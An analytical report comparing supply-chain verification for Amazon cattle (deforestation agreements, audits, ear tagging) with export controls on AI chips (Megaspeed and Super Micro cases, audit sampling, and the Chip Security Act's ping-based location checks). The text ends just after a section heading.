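Federal prosecutors in Pará sued both ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them. They also used the threat of lawsuits to persuade Brazilian retailers to boycott those slaughterhouses. From July 2009, meatpacking companies began signing legally binding agreements with the prosecutors, known by the Portuguese initials TAC. That October the four largest companies, JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin, also signed a voluntary agreement with Greenpeace, known as the G4.

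The prosecutors' agreement prohibits buying cattle from ranches with illegal clearing, and auditors now apply this rule to clearing since 22 July 2008. The Greenpeace agreement prohibits buying from ranches with any clearing since October 2009, even if the owner had a permit. Both also exclude ranches that have no CAR registration, use forced labour or are inside protected areas or Indigenous territories.

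Both agreements also cover indirect suppliers, but for more than a decade the companies routinely checked only the ranches that sold to them directly. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this rewards longer supply chains, because a rancher who cannot sell to the slaughterhouse can sell through an intermediary instead.

### Cleaner suppliers, but no measurable gain in forest

*Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2015) examined four JBS slaughterhouses that handled 30% of the cattle killed in Pará. JBS had published its daily purchases, which gave the researchers almost 55,000 transactions from October 2008 to December 2013. They matched 79% of these to CAR property boundaries and compared 2,723 supplying ranches with about 37,000 other properties within ten kilometres of a supplier.

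In 2009, 36% of the supplying ranches had cleared forest in the previous two years. By 2013, the share was 4%. Deforestation was falling across the region, so the researchers also tested whether recent clearing affected a ranch's chance of selling to JBS. They controlled for fixed differences between ranches and for yearly changes in conditions. Clearing made no difference before the agreements, but by 2013 it cut the chance of a sale by about half.

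The agreements also led ranchers to register. State rules had required registration since 2006, but in October 2009 only 2% of JBS's purchases came from registered ranches. By the end of 2013, the share was 96%. Of 56 JBS suppliers the researchers interviewed, 85% said they had registered so they could sell to JBS.

These results show that JBS bought from cleaner ranches, but not that this saved forest. About a third of the ranches that began supplying after the agreements had less than 1% of their land under forest, so they had almost nothing left to clear. Ranchers also told the researchers that moving cattle through a compliant ranch was common and accepted. "The cows are not embargoed, only the land" was a typical remark.

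Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, estimated how the agreements affected forest cover near slaughterhouses in Pará and Mato Grosso. They compared places and periods using differences in when companies signed the prosecutors' agreement and cases where signatories took over other firms' slaughterhouses. They found no average effect by the end of 2014, which they attributed to leakage. Later research found modest reductions in clearing where the companies in the Greenpeace agreement had a large share of the market.

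The soy traders' agreement, by comparison, cut clearing on suitable land by an estimated 35%. One of several differences between the two trades is that ranchers can make cattle from newly cleared land acceptable to buyers by moving them to an older farm for a few months, which soy farmers cannot do with a crop.

### Clearing on the ranches that nobody checked

In the later study of transit permits, Gibbs and colleagues measured how much the companies' checks left out. They counted a ranch as an indirect supplier if it had sold cattle to a direct supplier in the two years before that supplier sold to a slaughterhouse bound by either agreement. They also looked for other properties the same owners held in the same municipality that did not appear on any permit, and then added up the forest cleared on each group of properties.

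| Type of property | Forest cleared, 2009–2017 (hectares) | Routinely checked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers | 176,512 | Yes |
| Unlisted properties of direct suppliers | 204,670 | No |
| Indirect suppliers | 315,222 | No |
| Unlisted properties of indirect suppliers | 224,556 | No |

Only 19% of the clearing was on ranches that the companies checked. The true share was probably smaller, because the researchers could not map most indirect suppliers and did not follow the chain further back. They counted all clearings above 6.25 hectares, legal or not, but only 6% of the ranches had kept enough forest in 2008 to clear any of it legally.

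Unlisted properties can hide clearing even when only one rancher is involved. An owner with two adjoining properties can raise cattle on both and list on the permit only the one with no clearing. Among direct suppliers with unlisted properties, 24% had clearing on those properties and 16% had it on the property they listed.

#### How many animals came from cleared land?

About 80% of the cattle killed by the signatory slaughterhouses from 2013 to 2018 came from direct suppliers with some link to deforestation. For 14% of the cattle, the direct supplier had cleared forest. Another 66%, or 17.8 million animals, came from ranches that had not cleared forest themselves but had bought cattle from at least one ranch that had.

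The 80% figure measures exposure, and far fewer animals may have lived on cleared land. The indirect suppliers with clearing sold only 3.6 million animals to those otherwise clean ranches. Even if all of them went to signatory slaughterhouses, they would make up about 13% of the total. The 80% figure is so much higher because of mixing, since one purchase from a ranch with clearing casts doubt on the buyer's whole herd. The effect is greatest at the biggest ranches. The top 5% of direct suppliers sold nearly 60% of the cattle and bought from an average of 26 indirect suppliers a year.

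None of these numbers measures deliberate laundering, in which someone passes cattle through a compliant ranch to hide where they came from, because a rancher who buys calves without asking about their origin generates the same permits. Gibbs and colleagues found that 38% of direct suppliers stopped selling directly to the signatories during the study and continued as indirect suppliers. They suspect that some ranchers changed roles to avoid the checks, but others may have had ordinary business reasons.

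Human Rights Watch's *Delay on Tracing Cattle Endangers Brazil’s Amazon* (2026) describes five cases in which transit permits recorded cattle moving from illegal ranches in an Indigenous territory and a smallholder settlement to other ranches, and from those to JBS slaughterhouses. Sumaúma's *Amazônia no abate* (November 2026) linked one JBS plant in Pará to ranches where 12,900 hectares had been cleared.

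A coalition of campaign groups makes a much larger allegation, that JBS may have links to over 6.5 million hectares of Amazon clearing between 1988 and 2026. *JBS é denunciada por lavagem de dinheiro ligada a desmatamento ilegal* (Ojeda, 2026) reports JBS's objection that the coalition has not disclosed the data behind this allegation. The period also begins two decades before the agreements' cut-off dates, so the total is not a count of breaches.

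### The prosecutors' 2026 audits

To test compliance with the TAC, prosecutors require slaughterhouses to have an outside auditor examine a sample of their purchases. The latest results, in *3º Ciclo Unificado de Auditorias do TAC da Carne na Amazônia* (2026) from the federal prosecutors' office (MPF), cover purchases in 2023 and 2024. Where a company submitted no audit, the prosecutors ran an automatic analysis of its purchases.

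| State | Companies audited | Their share of the state's cattle | Irregular animals, audited companies | Irregular animals, companies without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pará | 14 of 54 | 89% | 5.4% | 33.0% (signatories), 35.9% (non-signatories) |
| Mato Grosso | 13 of 14 | 82% | 4.6% | 39.0% |
| Amazonas | 5 of 23 | 39% | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| Acre | 2 of 13 | 33% | 24.1% | 67.6% |

In Pará, signatories that submitted no audit did hardly better than companies that had never signed, so a signature without an audit seems to be worth little. But the figures do not prove that audits cause companies to buy more carefully, since a company that knows its purchases are bad has a reason to avoid an audit. Audits and automatic matching may also produce different errors, because an auditor can ask for documents that explain a suspicious purchase, while an automatic match may count it as irregular.

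Irregularity rates varied widely between companies. Three of Pará's 14 audited companies accounted for 88% of the irregular animals in the sample, and at one of them 91.6% of the animals failed. Of Acre's two audited companies, JBS had 0.3% irregular animals and the other had 83.4%. Counting transactions instead of animals gives a higher figure for Pará, 8.17%, according to Santos (2026), in *MPF audita 2023 e 2024 em frigoríficos da Amazônia e encontra falhas*.

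Repeated audits seem to have improved direct purchasing. The prosecutors tolerated up to 30% irregular animals in the 2018 audit but only 4% in 2026. JBS's rate in Pará rose to 32% in the third audit, then fell in each later one, reaching 2.3% in the seventh. O Eco reports that prosecutors have also begun to fine slaughterhouses that break the agreement.

However, the audits examine purchases from direct suppliers, so JBS's 2.3% does not cover the ranches where those animals lived earlier and is compatible with the cases that Human Rights Watch found. When the prosecutors presented the results in August, 17 years after the first companies signed, they also held a session on how to apply the rule on indirect suppliers.

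### Pará's plan to tag every animal

If each animal carried its own number, a buyer could pick out the 30 calves from the cleared ranch among the 170 others. In November 2023, Pará created a mandatory scheme to number each animal. According to The Nature Conservancy, a conservation group that supports the scheme, the plan is for each animal to get an electronic ear tag, which is scanned at every property the animal passes through.

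Governo do Pará's *Decreto nº 3.533, de 27 de novembro de 2023* (2023) originally required all cattle that moved to be tagged by the end of 2025, and the whole herd of about 26 million by December 2026. Lima's *From January 1st, only cattle and buffalo with individual identification* (2025) reports that on 1 December 2025 the state's animal health agency was still warning ranchers that only tagged animals could travel from January. The next day, Governor Helder Barbalho postponed both deadlines to 31 December 2030. Mano's *Brazil Amazonian state postpones cattle tracking key to preventing deforestation* (2025) reports that the federal government plans to ban the movement of untagged cattle throughout Brazil from 1 January 2033.

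Barbalho complained that international markets had not rewarded Pará for its work on the system. Imaflora, a Brazilian non-profit that certifies farm and forest products, said ranchers had asked for more time because they were having difficulty carrying out the plan. Human Rights Watch wants the governor to reverse the decision and says he never explained how keeping the supply chain opaque would help ranching. The complaint about markets has some merit, because tagging costs money even if buyers pay no more for a traceable animal.

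Progress has been slow, with only 0.2% of Pará's cattle tagged in 2025. Ranchers used 26,000 of the 70,000 tags that Amigos da Terra, an environmental group, made available in a 20-month pilot. The group estimates that working through slaughterhouses, especially medium-sized ones, could raise the tagged share to 30.2% by 2030 (Giusti 2026, *Projetos ampliam rastreabilidade bovina e requalificação de produtores no Pará*). That would still leave about 70% of the herd untagged when the new deadline arrives.

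#### Cost and resistance

The state pays for the tags and for fitting them on ranches with up to 100 animals. In a pilot, free tags saved each property an estimated average of about R$7,000. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Agricultura familiar ganha incentivo para aumentar produção* that more than 2,000 properties had started tagging by October 2026. That is about 2% of the roughly 98,000 establishments with cattle counted in Pará in the 2017 farm census.

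The state also offers family farmers R$20,000 each for fencing, replanting forest or improving pasture. The budget of about R$35 million would cover roughly 1,750 farmers, but the environment department did not say how much had reached farms.

Some small ranchers worry less about the tag than about what joining the programme would commit them to. The Solidaridad foundation visited 96 family farms to ask whether they would join the programme's route back to legal markets, which requires owners to restore forest they should not have cleared. Six agreed, 17 were undecided and 73 refused. Of those who refused, 38 said they would join only if the restoration terms changed. For 23 of those 38, the only obstacle was that the land to be restored included pasture they had just paid to improve, often the best on the farm.

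Larger ranchers may find the change easier. Mauro Lucio, who has 2,600 cattle, told The Gazette that the transition to the state scheme was easy because he had been tagging his animals since 2000 to manage the herd.

### Following the animal instead of the ranch

Tags would solve the problem of mixed herds, but a tag records an animal's movements only after someone attaches it. If a calf gets its tag at the second ranch, the record will not include the first. A buyer would also have to check each scan against a map of clearings, which still requires accurate property boundaries. Gibbs and colleagues argue that governments must keep enforcing environmental law on each property even after every animal has a tag. Otherwise ranchers could send traceable cattle from clean land to strict buyers and sell the rest elsewhere.

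When goods move between sites, finding no problem at the last site is weak evidence about the earlier ones, and better satellite images of the last site do not strengthen it. A buyer needs a record that stays with the item and lists every place it has been. The same is true of an AI chip that passes through several resellers, although a chip can leave the factory with a serial number, while a calf has no number until a rancher tags it.

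A number is of little use, though, if the buyer cannot see the record attached to it. Brazil has for years required a permit each time cattle are moved, and researchers with access to those permits could trace much of the supply chain without ear tags. The slaughterhouses still checked only the last ranch, partly because state agencies held the earlier permits and partly because nobody required the slaughterhouses to check earlier ranches.

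## Megaspeed and Super Micro: audits of exported AI chips

A slaughterhouse checking the origin of its cattle has to trace them back through earlier owners, whereas a chip seller has to trace its chips forward to later owners it may never have heard of. The US government's main tool for this is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and held by the right party.

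### How an end-use check works

Officials can visit before or after a sale. In a pre-licence check, they find out whether the proposed buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they compare the goods on site with the export documents and ask the buyer how it uses them. For AI chips, that means finding the servers and reading their serial numbers.

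The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks exported goods abroad using export control officers posted to American embassies and consulates, and agents who travel from the United States. Both usually need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company harder. If the government still hasn't allowed the check after another 60 days, BIS can start the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which brings licence requirements.

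BIS has few officers for the amount of trade it oversees. In 2023 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. The agency completed somewhat more than a thousand checks a year across all controlled products. Staffing may have grown since, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that even this would not fully close the gap in resources.

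Exporters can also do the checking, either voluntarily or because BIS makes it a condition of the sale. A third option is an independent auditor accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. To save on travel, an auditor can direct a video tour by someone at the site, though Avellar warns that video is easier to stage or manipulate than a visit.

### From the chip designer to the user

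After TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build them into servers and sell these to data-centre operators, either directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). The intermediaries include distributors, who buy in bulk, and resellers, who find individual customers. The company that ends up owning the servers may put them in someone else's building and rent them to users it never meets.

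Each company in this chain deals mainly with the next one, and may be wrong even about who that company is. In one American smuggling case, the buyer initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was an ordinary domestic sale and that the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Because the first sale was inside the United States, Lenovo had no foreign customer to visit.

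Later owners can be even less obvious. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Chinese financing filings in which the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

In December 2024, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a report in The Information cited by Fortune. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but the group counted only chips named explicitly in the documents. It recommends checking end users after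 the sale as well as before.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, including to Chinese firms. Founded in 2023, it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within three years. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and it did not explain how it paid for the chips.

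BIS opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement. The agents also interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The statement does not give the number of chips they saw.

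Nvidia did its own audit in late 2025, at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 (37%) unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, also draws on Bloomberg's reporting but describes the 50,000 differently. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low. An auditor who works from a list of 86,000 chips and finds them all will report none missing, even if another 50,000 were never on the list. That could explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be, although neither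 account establishes this.

Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. The servers might never have been there, or might have been moved before Bloomberg asked. An operator might also have known the tenant by another name, since Megaspeed has a Malaysian subsidiary called SpeedMatrix. A signed record of each visit, with the address and the serial numbers, would have made the discrepancy much easier to resolve.

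In November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company, Megaspeed brought 17,544 or more Nvidia GB300 chips into Malaysia, according to that country's trade records. An intermediary that already had the chips could have supplied them, in which case Nvidia's ban did not extend far enough down the supply chain. The BIS agents who visited in June could not have counted these chips, because they were imported after the visit.

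#### Megaspeed's denial and the investigations

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. In a December 2025 statement, which China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces in part, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made on-site inspections or reviews over six months, and that these had confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations". Bloomberg's investigation that month also found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, but it found that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the data centres it had available for them.

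The inspections are weaker evidence than Megaspeed suggests. BIS has not published a finding that clears the company, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June visit. But an open investigation does not prove that Megaspeed broke the law, and the US statement of 17 November 2026 announced no charges against the company.

Two other governments have looked into the same servers. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singapore's inquiry into possible false declarations began in February 2025 and also covers other firms. In February 2026 the police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but they issued a warning because they judged that the executive had knowingly understated their role in the company. Malaysia's trade ministry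 is working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A full list of serial numbers and addresses would help investigators. But a census in late 2026 can show only where the chips are now, so it could not distinguish a chip that left and came back from one that never moved.

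### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes them as a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. It does not name the manufacturer, but Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro.

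According to the indictment, the defendants directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. The manufacturer shipped the servers, often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, which sent them on to China. Prosecutors say false documents presented this company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants also allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and US officials who came to inspect the servers.

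The broker has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder denies the charges. The manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, told Fox News that it had put the two employees on leave and stopped working with the contractor.

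If the allegations are true, the company's compliance staff were checking sales that one of its directors was helping to disguise. They could still have asked where so many servers would get their electricity. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The reported buyer was a firm in Bangkok, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of such capacity. An exporter could make this comparison before shipping and ask for the data centre's address and power contract.

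### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to find every chip to discover that many are missing. Suppose a share *p* of the chips on a list is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that any one of them is present is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are present is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

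1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a company has 136,000 chips and 37% are missing, the reported gap at Megaspeed, an inspector who checks ten at random would find at least one missing 99% of the time. If only 1% are missing, ten checks would find one less than 10% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
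|---|---|---|
| 37% | About 50,000 | 7 |
| 10% | 13,600 | 29 |
| 5% | 6,800 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,360 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 136 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the company. Even 1% of Megaspeed's chips would be worth about $46 million at the average import price, so 300 checks would be cheap by comparison.

It takes fewer checks to find that chips are missing than to estimate how many. If an inspector looked for 100 randomly chosen chips and 37 were missing, the true share of missing chips could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 46%. For Megaspeed, that would be between about 38,000 and 63,000 chips. This result would justify a full count, but it would not be precise enough to establish in court how many chips were missing.

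A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If 1% of a compliant company's chips are away for repair or have mistakes in their records, 300 checks will turn up three of them on average. Treating one missing chip as proof of smuggling would therefore produce false alarms at almost every large site. The company needs a chance to produce the repair receipt, and the inspector needs to check that it is genuine.

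#### What the calculation depends on

The first requirement is a complete list of serial numbers. If the list omits 50,000 chips, an inspector could check every chip on it and find none missing. The list should therefore come from the manufacturer and its distributors, not the company under inspection, and officials should compare the total with customs records. Reporters noticed the discrepancy at Megaspeed by making that comparison.

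The inspector must also choose the chips at random from the whole list. Counting chips in halls that the owner chooses to show does not produce a random sample, however many the inspector counts. Checking all eight chips in one server is not much better than checking one, because the chips in a server usually move together. For 300 useful checks, the inspector should choose chips in about 300 different servers, which may be in several countries.

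Notice of an audit should be short, ideally hours or a few days, because an owner with a month to prepare can bring equipment back or borrow some. Short notice is difficult abroad, where officials often have to arrange the visit with the host government first. A contract could require the buyer to admit the seller's auditors at short notice, but it could not give American officials legal powers in another country.

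Finally, inspectors should count all of an owner's sites at the same time. If they visit one warehouse on Monday and another on Thursday, the owner could move the same servers from one to the other in between. BIS had one officer for Southeast Asia, so it would have needed more people to count chips at eight data centres at once. Electronic location checks could cover many sites at once if the chips are switched on and connected.

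Even a perfect count shows only which chips were present on the day of the inspection. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report that the AI company DeepSeek used Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China after they passed inspection in another country. Repeated surprise visits over the life of the chips would make this riskier for the owner. If each visit had a 95% chance of detecting missing chips, the chance of escaping detection in two independent visits would be one in 400, but only if the chips were already gone at the first visit.

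### Who should choose the auditor

Better sampling helps little if the auditor would prefer not to find anything. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

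The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to continue under the usual rules. For the others they made several changes together:

- the regulator's side assigned the auditor at random, so the factory had no choice;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements;
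- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

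The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random might do little if nobody repeated their measurements.

Nvidia has a similar, though not identical, conflict of interest when it audits Megaspeed. Megaspeed did not hire Nvidia as an auditor, but it had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia had found that the chips were missing, it could have lost a customer, exposed its earlier sales to scrutiny and weakened its public argument that there was no evidence of diversion. It also had a reason to be strict, because it could face penalties for selling to a smuggler. These incentives do not show that Nvidia's count was wrong, but outsiders cannot tell whether the audit was careful or lenient unless someone independent repeats part of it.

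The law firm's census is closer to the Gujarat arrangement, because Megaspeed chose the firm and is presumably paying it. Lawyers have professional duties and a reputation to protect, but so did many of Gujarat's auditors. Brazil's Green Grains Protocol has the same weakness, since each soy trader hires the auditor who checks its purchases.

BIS could apply the Gujarat rules to chips if it had the accreditation system that Avellar discusses. It would assign an accredited auditor to each large buyer, pay the auditor from a levy on exporters, and send its own officers to recount the chips at a random sample of sites. A 0.1% levy on Megaspeed's imports would have raised $4.6 million. The recounts would need far fewer officers than the original audits, but they would have to be frequent enough to worry the auditors.

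Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the inspectors were deceived, not that they knowingly ignored violations, so auditor independence would not have solved the whole problem. To avoid being fooled, an honest auditor also needs technical skill and a way to confirm a chip's identity without relying on its owner.

### Resellers and indirect suppliers

Chip resellers resemble the indirect suppliers in the cattle trade. A server maker that checks only its first customer misses later sales, just as a slaughterhouse that checks only the last ranch misses deforestation on earlier ones. Dishonest chip buyers, like dishonest ranchers, therefore have a reason to add another company to the chain.

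Individual chips are easier to identify than untagged cattle. One purchase of untagged cattle from a deforested ranch casts doubt on the buyer's whole herd. If a reseller buys 1,000 chips and 300 of them turn up in China, their serial numbers can show which chips they are and which sale they came from, so one customer's violation need not cast doubt on every chip the reseller has handled.

AI chips have no equivalent of Brazil's cattle transit permit to record their movements through every resale. Customs officers record a shipment when it crosses a border, but usually only by product type, quantity and value, and they record nothing when one Malaysian company sells chips to another.

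Governments could require each seller to report the serial numbers, the new owner and the new address whenever chips change hands. The original exporter could also require this reporting in its contracts, and end warranty coverage and future supply for anyone who failed to comply. Inspectors would then have a current list to sample from, and when a chip was missing they could start with its last recorded owner. Because a smuggler would not report the final sale, the last recorded owner would have to remain responsible for the chip until someone else accepted responsibility.

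## The Chip Security Act: measuring where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each advanced AI chip sold abroad. It would also require a reliable way to tell whether those chips have gone to China or another forbidden destination. One method it permits is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a signal from a trusted server to calculate the maximum distance between them.

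### What the bill would require

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June to add the bill to the House's annual defence bill. That text accepts four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
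- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware (the low-level code built into a device);
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A new cloud company in Malaysia might face both pings and audits, while an American company in Japan might only have to file attestations. Because an attestation is a kind of declaration, Commerce could accept one only if the American company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large cloud company that runs its own data centres could meet this condition, but a server maker that sells through resellers could not.

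The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not to chips inside the United States. If smugglers bought from an American seller, as in the Lenovo case, the chips would not need location software until they went abroad, and the smugglers would be unlikely to comply then. Designers could close this gap by including the software in every chip they sell.

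The bill gives Commerce a series of deadlines. The dates in the last column assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the requirement in place | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
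| First review of possible improvements | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Any improvements from that review become compulsory | Two years after the review | 31 December 2030 |

Commerce would also have some freedom to require very little. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's version requires verification only as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, which must be technically feasible and cost-effective. If Commerce disliked the idea, it could recommend a weak mechanism and then require nothing more.

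It could also waive the requirements altogether, but only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance.

#### The clause on kill switches

The bill states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, because the bill leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law unchanged.

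The same clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Any pings Commerce requires will therefore have to work through software or firmware, and can be only as secure as the chips' existing hardware allows.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the bill's final text was expected within days. For the Act to become law, both chambers would still have to pass that text and the president would have to sign it.

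The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March, according to American Compass, a think tank that campaigned for it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said that the Senate's package of changes to the defence bill would include the act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own version of the defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

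Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three chip bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, described this as the first time Scott had signalled support. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is much more likely to pass as part of one than on its own. However, negotiators had already softened one of the other two bills, and the final wording of this one may also differ from the June text.

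### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification has five steps:

1. Before the chip leaves the factory, its designer stores a secret key inside it and keeps the matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
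4. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the public key.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

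Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip can be no more than 200,000 × 0.008 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is outside mainland China. It could be in Singapore, anywhere in peninsular Malaysia or on much of Sumatra, and this one measurement does not show which.

In practice the chip is probably much closer than 800 kilometres, because cables seldom run in a straight line and every router on the way adds a delay. Radio signals and the lasers between some satellites are faster than ordinary fibre. They travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, which would raise the limit for an 8-millisecond reply to 1,200 kilometres, still well short of mainland China.

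#### Why a smuggler cannot speed up the reply

The owner of a chip can delay its reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal still has to cover the distance in both directions. The owner also can't prepare the reply in advance, because the random number is different each time. Delaying the reply therefore doesn't help a smuggler who has a chip in Shenzhen and needs it to seem closer to Singapore than it is.

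A fast reply is therefore much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or it might be just across the strait in Malaysia on a congested network. To deal with congestion, the server can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply. One valid reply in 8 milliseconds is enough, even if a hundred others were slow. Brazil's forest mappers similarly pick the least cloudy image of the dry season.

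The server also has to be much closer to the chip than the forbidden territory is. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server in Singapore could never show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China. A server in Hanoi could, but only if the reply arrived in less than about 1.3 milliseconds. With several servers, each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

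### What depends on the secret key

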